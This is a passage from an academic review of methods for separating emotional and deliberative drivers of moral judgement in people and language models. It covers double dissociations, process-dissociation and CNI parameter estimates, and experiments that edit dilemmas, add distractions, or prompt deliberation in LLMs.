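Chatham and Badre use a planning study by Kaller and colleagues to illustrate the limits of a double dissociation. Kaller and colleagues varied how far ahead people had to search to solve a puzzle, and how much the goal left open about the order of the steps (its ambiguity). The two factors had roughly additive effects on response times, which one process could explain as well as two. But in brain scans, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex responded more to ambiguity, and the right responded more to search depth.

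Now suppose both manipulations only change how many moves a person has to look ahead, ambiguity by a little and search depth by a lot. Suppose also that the left region is most active when the number of moves is small, and the right region when it is large. The scans would show the same double dissociation even with only one process. Chatham and Badre point out that some account like this is always available for a simple double dissociation, though they don't believe this one is true of the brain.

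Their remedy is to combine the manipulations. Participants solve puzzles with ambiguity only, search depth only, both, or neither, while the experimenter measures both regions. If there are two processes, this 2×2×2 design (ambiguity, depth, region) should show the left region responding to ambiguity whatever the search depth, and the right region responding to search depth whatever the ambiguity.

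A single-process account must place all four conditions on one scale. If ambiguity adds one move and search depth adds two, the conditions require zero, one, two and three extra moves. The left region would have to be quiet at zero, active at one, quiet at two and active at three. Chatham and Badre consider a response that reverses twice so unlikely that the single-process account becomes practically untenable. This argument assumes that the two demands add together. If the combined condition required less looking ahead than search depth alone, a single reversal would be enough to explain the data.

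Another method, state-trace analysis, plots the score on one test against the score on the other, with one point for each condition. If a single process drives both scores, and both rise as it gets stronger, all the points lie on a curve that never turns downwards. The invented scores don't fit such a curve, because the model without Y does worse on the rule test and better on the outcome test than the model without X. The two tests need not be equally hard, since the curve can have any shape as long as it doesn't fall. However, the differences have to be larger than chance variation, and the method doesn't rule out a single process whose effects reverse, as in the look-ahead example.

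There may also be two real processes that don't correspond to the two tasks. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, simulated a reading disorder in which people with brain damage make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". These patients usually read concrete words better than abstract ones, but one, CAV, read abstract words better. This double dissociation might suggest that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

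Plaut and Shallice's simulated neural network has no such systems. It converts a written word into a meaning, represented as a pattern of features, and then into a pronunciation. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, an earlier report, explains that abstract words have fewer features. Every word uses both a direct path from spelling to meaning and a "clean-up" loop that pulls a rough pattern towards a familiar meaning. Damage to the direct path mostly harms abstract words, because their few features give the loop less information for correcting the pattern. Severe damage to the loop mostly harms concrete words, which rely on it more.

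The double dissociation reveals a real division in this network between the direct path and the loop. But a researcher who called them the abstract-word system and the concrete-word system would be wrong about both. Similarly, if removing a component makes a language model give fewer deontological answers, that alone doesn't show that the component represents duties or an aversion to harm.

Training after the damage can also exaggerate a dissociation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and then retrained it, to study a disorder in which people struggle with irregularly spelled words, especially rare ones. Immediately after the damage, the network showed this pattern only weakly, but retraining turned it into a strong dissociation. Anyone who trains a language model further after disabling a component should therefore also test it before the extra training.

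### Estimating two inclinations from one set of answers

A standard sacrificial dilemma provides only one outcome measure, because approving of the harm means not rejecting it. A rise in approval could therefore come from more concern for outcomes or from less resistance to causing harm. Conway and Gawronski (2013) addressed this in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* by adapting process dissociation, a method from memory research.

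The method compares two versions of each dilemma. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, describe one of Conway and Gawronski's pairs. In the incongruent version, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady, so the deontological and utilitarian inclinations conflict. In the congruent version, a group of children is standing where the old lady was. Swerving no longer leads to the better outcome, so both inclinations favour rejecting it.

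Let U be the probability that a concern for outcomes decides the answer. If it doesn't, let D be the probability that an inclination against causing harm decides it. If neither does, the method assumes that the person accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, the person therefore rejects the harm if outcomes decide, or if outcomes don't decide and the inclination against harm does:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

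In an incongruent dilemma, a concern for outcomes leads to acceptance, so only the second route leads to rejection:

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the incongruent rate by 1 − U gives D. If someone rejects the harm in 90% of congruent and 60% of incongruent dilemmas, U is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and D is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86.

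Suppose a manipulation lowers D to 0.50 and leaves U unchanged. The rejection rates in the congruent and incongruent dilemmas then both fall by 25 percentage points. A rise in U alone could produce the same incongruent rate, but it would raise the congruent rate.

| | U | D | Reject, congruent | Reject, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.86 | 90% | 60% |
| Only D falls | 0.30 | 0.50 | 65% | 35% |
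| Only U rises | 0.59 | 0.86 | 94% | 35% |

A researcher who used only the incongruent dilemmas, as most of the older studies did, could not tell the last two rows apart.

Conway and Gawronski reported a double dissociation between these estimates. Mental load lowered U and left D unchanged, while a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D and left U unchanged. Dual-process theory predicts this pattern, which is better evidence for the theory than a change in approval rates would be. But the load effect is not well established, since Rehren found no significant effect in a meta-analysis when pooling the studies that used process dissociation.

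It is also unclear what D measures. Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects aversion to harmful acts, including an experiment in which telling people to suppress their emotional reactions lowered D but not U, but they also cite evidence that it can reflect explicit thought about moral principles. Other results show that emotion also affects U, since making the outcome more aversive raised both U and D. This fits the idea of currency emotions, which give the people on the track their weight in the comparison.

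The equations also count a general tendency to say "no" as part of D. If a person becomes five percentage points more likely to reject the harm in both kinds of dilemma, the rates in the example become 95% and 65%. U stays at 0.30 and D rises to 0.93, even though the person may be no more averse to harm. This could easily happen with a language model whose developer rewarded cautious answers.

### Separating norms from a preference for doing nothing

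In the dilemmas used so far, following the norm always means doing nothing. The CNI model, a statistical model that Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to separate following the norm from doing nothing. It uses four versions of each dilemma, in which a norm either forbids or demands the act and the benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the harms. When a norm demands the act, someone else is usually about to cause harm and the participant can stop them.

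The CNI model has three parameters. C is the probability that consequences decide the answer. If they don't, N is the probability that the norm does. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. An I of 0.5 therefore means no general preference. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, give the equation for an act that a norm demands and whose benefits exceed its costs:

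P(act) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The other versions use the same terms but leave out the C term when the costs are greater, and the (1 − C)N term when the norm forbids the act. If C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.6, the predicted rates of acting are as follows.

| | Benefits greater | Costs greater |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act | 47% | 17% |
| Norm demands the act | 75% | 45% |

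The columns differ by C, and the equations require this difference to be the same in both rows. The rows differ by (1 − C)N.

These equations imply that, for acts a norm forbids, U equals C and D equals N + (1 − N)I, so D is 0.76 in this example. D therefore combines sensitivity to norms with a general preference for doing nothing, while the CNI model estimates the two separately.

The methods lead to different conclusions about mental load. In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale report two studies with the CNI model in which load increased the preference for inaction but did not change sensitivity to consequences or to norms. They suggest that people would rather do nothing when they feel unable to make a well-informed decision. By the equations above, a rise in I alone would raise D and leave U unchanged, but Conway and Gawronski found that U fell and D stayed the same. The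 two sets of experiments therefore found different effects of load, not just different ways to describe the same effect. They used different dilemmas, which may partly explain this.

The CNI model has also changed the interpretation of results on psychopathic traits. People with more of these traits give more consequentialist answers in the standard dilemmas, but studies with the CNI model find that they are less sensitive to both consequences and norms, and have a weaker preference for inaction. Their approval of harm therefore doesn't seem to come from concern for the greater number.

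Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the CNI model depends on answers that make little sense. It can estimate I only if some people go against both the norm and the consequences. They argue that most people who do this have understood the dilemma differently from the experimenter. A trait or manipulation that seems to change sensitivity to norms may instead change how people read ambiguous stories.

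They illustrate this with a health provider that can afford either a screening test for all its members, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for a random half, which would save 1,100. A norm of equal treatment favours the first option and the consequences favour the second. If the cheaper test saved more lives, there would be no reason to choose the other. If people split evenly when the norm and the consequences conflict, and never go against both, then C is 0.5, N is 1 and I can't be estimated. Clearer dilemmas would therefore remove the responses the CNI model needs to estimate I.

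Baron and Goodwin also doubt that the I parameter measures a stable bias. A general preference for inaction should affect all four versions, so people who act more often in one should tend to do so in the others. In the original data, the four rates had essentially no consistency when treated as a single test.

In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020), Gawronski, Conway and colleagues concede part of an earlier version of this critique, accepting that a preference for inaction can itself follow a deontological norm, such as "first, do no harm". They reply that the CNI model fits the data well and describes patterns of answers without assuming anything about the mental processes behind them. Baron and Goodwin accept that the fit is good but point out that a model can fit well and still give systematically wrong estimates. But if N describes only a pattern of answers,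 a change in N also can't show whether emotion or reasoning produced the change.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the further assumption that C and N stay the same across the four versions. This might be false if a norm against killing is stronger than a norm that demands stopping a killer. The standard design has too few answer rates to estimate separate values, so they gave 486 people the extra option of skipping a dilemma. The assumption failed for both C and N, and a second experiment replicated the result. Process dissociation makes a similar assumption about U and D that may fail in the same way, so small differences in any of these estimates deserve little confidence.

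### Conditions for a study of an AI judgement

A dissociation study of a language model should manipulate at least one suspected affective driver and one suspected deliberative driver. For example, an experimenter could weaken a direction for fear and, separately, prevent written reasoning. Researchers who have found separate directions for rules and consequences could manipulate those instead, but that would test a different distinction, since a model can apply a rule by reasoning. The study should include all four combinations and several strengths of each manipulation, because a single process whose effects reverse can look like two processes when there are only a few conditions.

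The study also needs two outcome measures that can vary independently. Approval and rejection of the same dilemma are a single measure. One option is to record separately how much the verdict changes with the number of lives at stake and how much it changes when the harm is caused by a switch instead of a push. Another is to estimate U and D, preferably including versions in which the norm requires action, so that a general tendency to refuse isn't mistaken for aversion to harm.

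U and D are hard to use when answers are very consistent. If someone always gives the consequentialist answer, U is 1 and D is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude five people for this reason. Many language models give the same verdict on a dilemma almost every time, so experiments on them should use many dilemmas and record the probability of each answer.

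The two measures should be about equally difficult, or equally easy to move. Otherwise a manipulation with a uniform effect may look selective. Suppose a model answers "no" with 99% probability to one question and 60% to another, and a manipulation lowers the log-odds of "no" by one unit for both. The first probability falls to 97% and the second to 36%. An experimenter who compared percentages would see a dissociation, though the effect on both questions was the same. Comparing log-odds helps, as does choosing questions with similar starting probabilities.

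Each manipulation also needs a separate check that it worked as intended. Capraro points out that telling people to rely on emotion or reason may lead them to answer as they think an emotional or rational person would. This worry is greater for a language model, which was trained on many descriptions of both kinds of person. Instead of relying on instructions, the experimenter should show that weakening a fear direction makes the model less cautious in tasks unrelated to the dilemmas, and that weakening an unrelated direction by the same amount doesn't change the verdicts in the same way.

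These checks are needed to justify calling a driver affective or deliberative, because the dissociation can't do so. Lyu and colleagues had 124 people discuss dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from duties or from consequences. The duty chatbot raised only D, and the consequence chatbot raised only U. This is a double dissociation, but both manipulations consisted of arguments, so it gives no reason to think that D is emotional and U is not. In a second experiment, which had a control group, the duty chatbot also lowered U, so the original separation was less clean than it looked.

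Finally, the experimenter should state in advance a prediction that could fail. Ludwig and colleagues predicted that using a victim as a means, rather than harming them as a side effect, would raise D and leave U unchanged, but they found that it raised D and lowered U. An equally specific prediction for a language model would be that weakening a fear direction lowers D and leaves U unchanged. Rejections should then fall by the same number of percentage points whether or not the harm leads to the better overall outcome. If they fall only where it does, the manipulation has changed something other than D.

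## Experiments that change the question put to the model

An experimenter who can't look inside a model can still control what it reads. In the basic design, two versions of a case describe the same act with the same consequences and differ in one feature, such as whether the narrator is afraid. If the verdicts differ, that feature is a driver. John Mikhail used the same design with people in his looped-track cases, which differ only in what stops the trolley.

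The inference fails if the edit changed more than the experimenter intended, or if the model would have changed its verdict anyway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how often verdicts change without an edit. It used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was to blame. Over three runs on an unchanged post, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in about 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. An edit that flips 5% of verdicts may therefore have had no effect.

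### Adding an emotion to the story

Saim and Jiang's experiment on the narrator's emotion follows this design. They took 4,678 short situations from the same forum, choosing ones on which moral opinions differ. For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one emotion from a positive list (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride, relief) and one from a negative list (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse, sadness). It then inserted each emotion using a template such as "Feeling relief, I ..." or "Out of anger, I ...", or an adverb such as "angrily". GPT-5.1 was instructed not to explain the emotion. The seven models then rated the original and the two altered versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

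Saim and Jiang did the same with 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. The claims come in sets of four that are nearly identical, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a narrator might expect a boyfriend to take them to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because the narrator cheated on him. They counted a reversal when an emotion changed whether the reasonable or the unreasonable claims had the higher average rating.

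The rating columns below show the average change for the everyday situations, and the last column shows the share of fairness sets that reversed.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Negative, without remorse | Reversals (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | −1.46 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | −0.98 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | −0.04 | 14% / 16% |
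| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.38 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | −0.68 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.47 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.37 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 | | |

The large shifts were mostly in small models. The judgements of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash barely changed, and developers have since replaced both with stronger models, so these results give little reason to expect large shifts in current ones. The shifts were about as large for situations on which most people agree, so borderline cases don't explain them.

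Saim and Jiang don't provide a baseline for the reversal rates, and rates of 3% or 4% could easily come from a model's ordinary inconsistency. They also report that emotions narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18% to 58% of sets, depending on the model and the emotion, but random changes in the ratings would narrow a gap about as often as they widened it. The reversal rates of 16% to 20% in the most sensitive models are more convincing.

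Compassion raised ratings most, while anger and disgust lowered them. Remorse raised ratings in most models, and relief lowered them in several. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because GPT-5.1 chose emotions to suit each situation. It presumably chose remorse for situations in which someone might feel it, so comparing remorse with anger partly means comparing different acts. Assigning the emotions at random would have avoided this.

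Four human annotators rated 100 situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one annotator gave higher ratings with positive emotions and lower ratings with negative ones. Four people are too few to establish Saim and Jiang's conclusion that people don't show the systematic shifts that models do. Two of the seven models also gave slightly higher ratings with negative emotions, and GPT-5.1's average shifts were no larger than the annotators'. Remorse raised the ratings of all four annotators and most models. The results fit the simpler conclusion that small models overreact to a named emotion.

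The prompt may have encouraged the models to judge the versions differently, because it showed all three together and told the model to consider how much the emotions changed the moral acceptability. Showing each version in a separate conversation, without mentioning emotion, would have been a better test.

### Emotion as evidence about the narrator

Even a perfectly reliable shift would not show that the judgement had an affective rather than a deliberative driver. Anger, like remorse, can count as a reason, because "Out of anger, I ..." states a motive, and a courtroom judge may consider that motive without feeling anything. Saim and Jiang wanted the emotion to be a signal unconnected with the act. They appeal to affect-as-information theory, which holds that people consult their own feelings when they evaluate something, but the emotions in their experiment belonged to the person being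 judged.

The results for remorse and relief favour the explanation that models treat the emotion as evidence. If only its pleasantness mattered, remorse should lower ratings as sadness does, and relief should raise them. Relief may lower them because it suggests that the narrator expected trouble. Among the other emotions, pleasant ones mostly raised ratings and unpleasant ones mostly lowered them. Both explanations predict this, since angry acts, for example, often do have worse motives.

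Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found similarly mixed effects when they made short additions to the forum posts. Three additions that made the narrator look bad, including "I feel like I messed up here", led models to blame the narrator more. Remorse had counted in narrators' favour, but on a question about how acceptable the act was rather than who was to blame. A reader drawing inferences could treat an admission of fault as evidence about what happened and remorse as evidence about character. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also counted against the narrator, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. A reader's suspicion would explain that effect much more easily than a mood would.

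Several controls could separate the two explanations:

- State the same information without the emotion, for example "I now think this was wrong". If the rating rises as much as it does with remorse, the emotion added nothing.
- Give the emotion an unrelated cause, such as a lost football match. It then says little about the narrator's motive, so any remaining effect is harder to explain as evidence.
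- Give the emotion to a bystander, or to the judge.
- Add a neutral phrase of the same length, since the original versions had no opening phrase at all.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put a short, unrelated story before each moral question. Of the 30 stories they collected, a third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out events serious enough to excuse someone from ordinary duties, such as a death in the family.

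One experiment put unpleasant, pleasant or neutral stories before choices with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the action that followed the moral rule by over 30 percentage points on average, but pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. The largest difference between unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was a little over 10 points, so most of the drop came from adding a story of any kind.

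An experiment by Shaw and colleagues gives better evidence for an effect of mood. They asked models whether 500 everyday actions were wrong, and put the story in the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions. The story therefore described the judge's experience, not that of the person being judged. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen3-4B answered "It's wrong" by over 20 percentage points compared with no story, and by over 15 compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. A bad smell experienced by the judge is no evidence about someone else's conduct, so treating the story as evidence doesn't explain the effect.

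The model may still have been predicting what a person in a bad mood would say. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason before choosing an action, the effect shrank but did not disappear. In one case the model wrote that a bad experience with a roommate might influence the user's decision. There the model was using the mood to predict somebody's decision, which is closer to deliberation than to feeling.

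In dual-process theory, a stronger emotional response makes people refuse to cause harm. Unpleasant stories made the models in this study break moral rules more often, though they also made the models judge other people more harshly. The stories therefore don't seem to have strengthened the aversion to harming someone that the theory describes.

The finding that models overreact to emotion seems to conflict with earlier work on the same forum. According to Saim and Jiang, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) found that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on. That study covered seven models and over 10,000 posts, according to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*. Both findings could be correct. In a real post, the emotion is spread through a long account and the reader has to notice it. Saim and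 Jiang instead add one or two words that name the emotion and ask the model what difference it makes. A model could easily miss the subtle cue and overreact to the label. Shaw and colleagues' finding that their stories had less consistent effects on long forum posts than on one-line questions fits this explanation. Adding a named emotion to full-length posts would test it.

### Emotional detail and stated benefits

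Emotion can also come from the people an act would help. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent harm, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages, and added one of three kinds of detail. Consequentialist details spelled out the benefit ("to prevent greater loss of life"), emotional details described the suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), and relational details replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. They tested 22 models with reasoning features switched off.

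Most of the added details made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Consequentialist details had the largest average effect, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to the emotional and relational ones. In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the scenarios, relational details shifted people's answers by 12.2 points, emotional ones by 10.5 and consequentialist ones by 8.3.

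A description of screaming hostages also implies that they are suffering more, so a reader who only compares outcomes should respond to it. Consequentialist detail could equally strengthen a model's representation of the victims' distress. We therefore can't conclude that outcomes move models and feelings move people just from which details each responds to.

All three kinds of detail also favour the same answer, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant edits as a control. Most models began well below a 50% chance of breaking the rule, so any edit that made them less certain would look like a move towards breaking it. Growing uncertainty should have moved the most rule-abiding models furthest, but the shift was about the same size whatever a model's starting point. The models therefore probably responded to the content of the details, but the experiment can't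 show whether emotional and consequentialist details worked through different processes.

Stating the consequences doesn't always have a large effect on a model's decisions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (June 2026) compared decisions on the same dilemmas with and without a statement of the consequences and found the same decision in 73% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

### Wording as a rival driver

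Sometimes a model's verdict depends on words that are neither emotional nor relevant to the reasons for it. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no obligation, and asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expresses a duty. GPT-4o judged 2% of the everyday sentences deontic without such a word and 98% with one. Negative forms such as "must not" had nearly the same effect.

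People also respond to these words, but less strongly. Adding one of the words raised people's average rating of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

Sensitivity to keywords could easily mislead a study of rules and outcomes. If one version of a dilemma mentions a rule using the words "you must not" and the other mentions outcomes without those words, a model might give more deontological answers to the first just because of that phrase. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model was applying a rule or was averse to breaking one.

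However, the result has less to do with moral judgement than the name "bias" suggests. The main question was about what a sentence expresses, and "You must take an umbrella" arguably expresses a requirement. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without a keyword. Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, and asked whether the obligation still held. The keywords made little difference to these answers, so they seem to affect how a model classifies a sentence much more than how it resolves a conflict.

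More guidance also reduces the keyword effect. On average, models classified 88% of everyday sentences containing a keyword as deontic. This fell to 41% when they were given four labelled examples, and to 28% when they were also asked for reasoning.

Perspective had a larger effect on verdicts about real conflicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote forum posts in the third person, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Rewriting them in the first person without the forum's usual language flipped 21.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts, including some with other kinds of edits, and agreed that all preserved the core conflict. Both rates are far above the rate for trivial edits, even though the rewrites added no emotion or new facts. The rewrites may have removed some emotion, because a neutral account of a quarrel loses the narrator's tone. Researchers who add emotion to first-person posts therefore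 can't assume that the first-person voice is neutral.

When the prompt didn't ask for a verdict, models also answered differently, mostly offering support and practical advice. The share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, based on how another model sorted the free-form answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models act as moral judges because the prompt asks them to. If so, a harsh verdict may result as much from the form of the question as from the story.

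### Distraction by images

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested something that resembles mental load in six models that accept images and text. The text version described each dilemma in words. The image version showed the scene as a video-game-style picture with the description printed on it. In an intermediate caption version, the model first described the picture and copied out its text, then judged the dilemma from those notes.

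The experimenters varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. In text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted about 10% of the time in text but nearly always with pictures, even when more lives would be lost than saved. The caption version mostly gave the same results as the text version, so extra detail was not the main cause. Models could also copy the printed text almost perfectly, so they had not simply misread it.

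Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures activate something like intuition, which overrides deliberation. The loss of sensitivity to numbers fits this, but their other results don't fit dual-process theory well. The theory predicts that a more intuitive judge will be more reluctant to use a person as a means. In LLaMA-3.2-90B, using a person as a means changed the log-odds of acting by −0.42 in text, −0.24 with captions and +0.06 with pictures. The reluctance disappeared along with the sensitivity to numbers, and a general loss of information between the picture and the verdict would produce both changes.

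In Qwen3-VL-8B, the estimated contribution of the number of lives to the model's decisions fell from about 22% with captions to under 5% with pictures, while that of the characters' attributes, such as race, gender and profession, rose from 58% to 95%. The contributions add up to 100%, so one can rise just because the others fall, and these figures are only weak evidence of a switch from calculation to prejudice. In a separate experiment, preferences between most groups of people became weaker with pictures.

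The pictures contained the dilemma itself, so the experiment changed the medium, whereas a person under cognitive load reads the same dilemma while doing a second task. The irrelevant pictures that Shaw and colleagues showed to two small models are closer to a distraction, and the largest average drop in rule-following was only 1.14 percentage points compared with no picture. The medium may matter because developers do most of their safety training with text, as Yang and colleagues also suggest. Gemini-2.5-flash often refused to answer in text but almost never with pictures, which supports this explanation.

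### Asking for more thought

To find out how a model reached its verdicts, an experimenter has to change the amount of deliberation and observe the effect. Comparing the verdicts with people's intuitive and considered ones doesn't show this. *Moral Safety in LLMs* compares models with human "System 1" (quick, intuitive) and "System 2" (slower, deliberate) votes. Models agreed with the System 1 votes in 62% to 88% of cases and with the System 2 votes about as often.

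The simplest experiment is to ask the model for its explanation before its verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this on 100 unedited forum posts, 22.8% of the verdicts differed from those given when the verdict came first. That figure alone doesn't show that deliberation caused the changes, because moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts without giving the models any extra opportunity to think. Explaining first may make verdicts a little less one-sided, since models blamed one side alone in 67.2% of cases when they explained first and 71.0% when they gave the verdict first. With the instructions in the system prompt, they did so in 78.8%. Models built to reason at length also flipped 19.4% of their verdicts under such prompt changes.

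*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a better control. It tests models that act against their own moral judgement when a scenario gives them an incentive. Before acting, a model either thought about what was at stake or did a non-moral task of the same length. In both models that had shown a gap between judgement and action, thinking about the stakes brought actions closer to judgement than the other task did. After thinking about the stakes, Llama-3.1 chose the violating option about 0.3 times as often as after the non-moral task, and OLMo-3 about 0.7 times as often.

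The written reflection therefore helped drive the choice, beyond any effect of writing more text. It reduced violations by almost the same proportion when the experimenters removed the incentive, so there is no clear sign that it worked by helping the model resist temptation, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect of that kind. In OLMo-3, merely naming the norm accounted for about a third of the benefit, with wide uncertainty (0.18 to 0.64), so some of what looks like weighing reasons may just be the effect of a reminder of the rule.

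Discussion is another way to add deliberation. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate dilemmas alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Each group talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement, then each member gave a private rating from 1 to 7. In personal dilemmas such as the push, models rated the harmful act as more acceptable after group discussion than when alone. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas. All six models showed the overall effect, which was strongest in Gemma 3, while GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three.

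Human groups also become more accepting of sacrifice, and the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas is what we would expect if discussion helped reasoning overcome an aversion. But a group of models writes much more than a model working alone, and its members are told to agree. A fair comparison would have one model write as much on its own, or have a group discuss an unrelated subject for six rounds. Keshmirian and colleagues measured the emotional language in the arguments, and it did not explain the shift.

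The shift also had more than one component. A questionnaire measured impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone) separately from instrumental harm (willingness to harm some people to benefit others). In GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, discussion changed both significantly and in opposite directions, which a single "more utilitarian" score would hide.

Keshmirian and colleagues also gave the models dilemmas from the CNI questionnaire, but compared ratings across the four types of dilemma instead of estimating C, N and I. With all the models combined, ratings rose significantly only where the norm and the consequences both favoured acting (p = 0.045). They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, which an earlier study also found in human groups.

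The equations of the CNI model suggest otherwise. In the earlier worked example, if discussion raises only C, from 0.3 to 0.5, the rate of acting when the benefits outweigh the costs rises from 75% to 82% where the norm demands the act, but from 47% to 62% where the norm forbids it. Greater sensitivity to consequences should therefore have been easier to see where the norm forbids the act, but the combined ratings didn't change significantly there. The equations describe choices and apply only roughly to ratings, but the mismatch is large, and a p-value of 0.045 is weak support for any explanation.

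The models also differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only where the act had the better outcome but broke a norm, while Llama 3.3 groups shifted in several types of dilemma at once. Estimating C, N and I separately for each model, from its probability of acting in all four types, would show which of these tendencies discussion changes. It would also show whether a group had only become more willing to approve of acting in general, because a fall in I alone raises the rate of acting by the same amount in every type.

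## What models report about their feelings and reasons

Psychologists often ask people how a case made them feel and why they judged it as they did. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions without examining its internal workings. The answers are harder to interpret than they look, because a rating of anger may not reflect anything present before the question, and a stated reason may have played no part in the decision.

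### Rating an emotion before punishing

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied punishment in a three-player game. The first two players earn 30 points together, and the first splits them either equally or in their own favour, by up to 20 points to 10. The third player has no stake in the split but receives 10 points and can pay between 0 and 9 of them to cut the first player's earnings to zero. The third player gains nothing by punishing, and people who punish anyway often do so out of anger at unfairness.

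People and models played the third player for 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten costs. After seeing each split, and again after deciding, they rated the valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm to excited) of their emotion on scales from −100 to +100.

The main study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 "agents", and a second study added 142 people. Each agent was a model given the persona of one participant, with that person's age, gender and scores on five questionnaires, including one on sensitivity to injustice. Four models each played all 1,017 personas, so the evidence concerns only four models. They were GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four are now old, and the newest version dates from May 2025.

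The models mostly reported stronger emotions than people did, and they punished more often. The odds of punishing were about 12 times higher for o3-mini than for people, and about 45 times higher for R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models tended to accept an equal split and punish unequal ones, but they punished a 20:10 split about as often as a 16:14 one. Cost affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

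For unfair splits, more negative ratings were associated with more punishment in people and in all four models, after controlling for cost. People and all the models except GPT-3.5 also reported a more positive change in emotion after punishing than after accepting.

Emotion may have led to the punishment, as Liu and colleagues conclude. But they also compare the jump at 16:14 to a learned rule, and we would expect the same jump from a model that applies the rule "punish any unequal split". If that model also gave negative ratings because it recognised the split as unfair, it could produce much the same results.

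### What mediation and SHAP scores show

Liu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether the effect of an unfair split on punishment passes through emotion. The analysis estimates how much the split changes the emotion rating and how well that rating predicts punishment when the split is held constant, then multiplies the two estimates. The product was significant in people and in all four models. As punishing became more expensive, the estimated effect through emotion shrank in people but grew in o3-mini and R1, the two models trained to reason at length.

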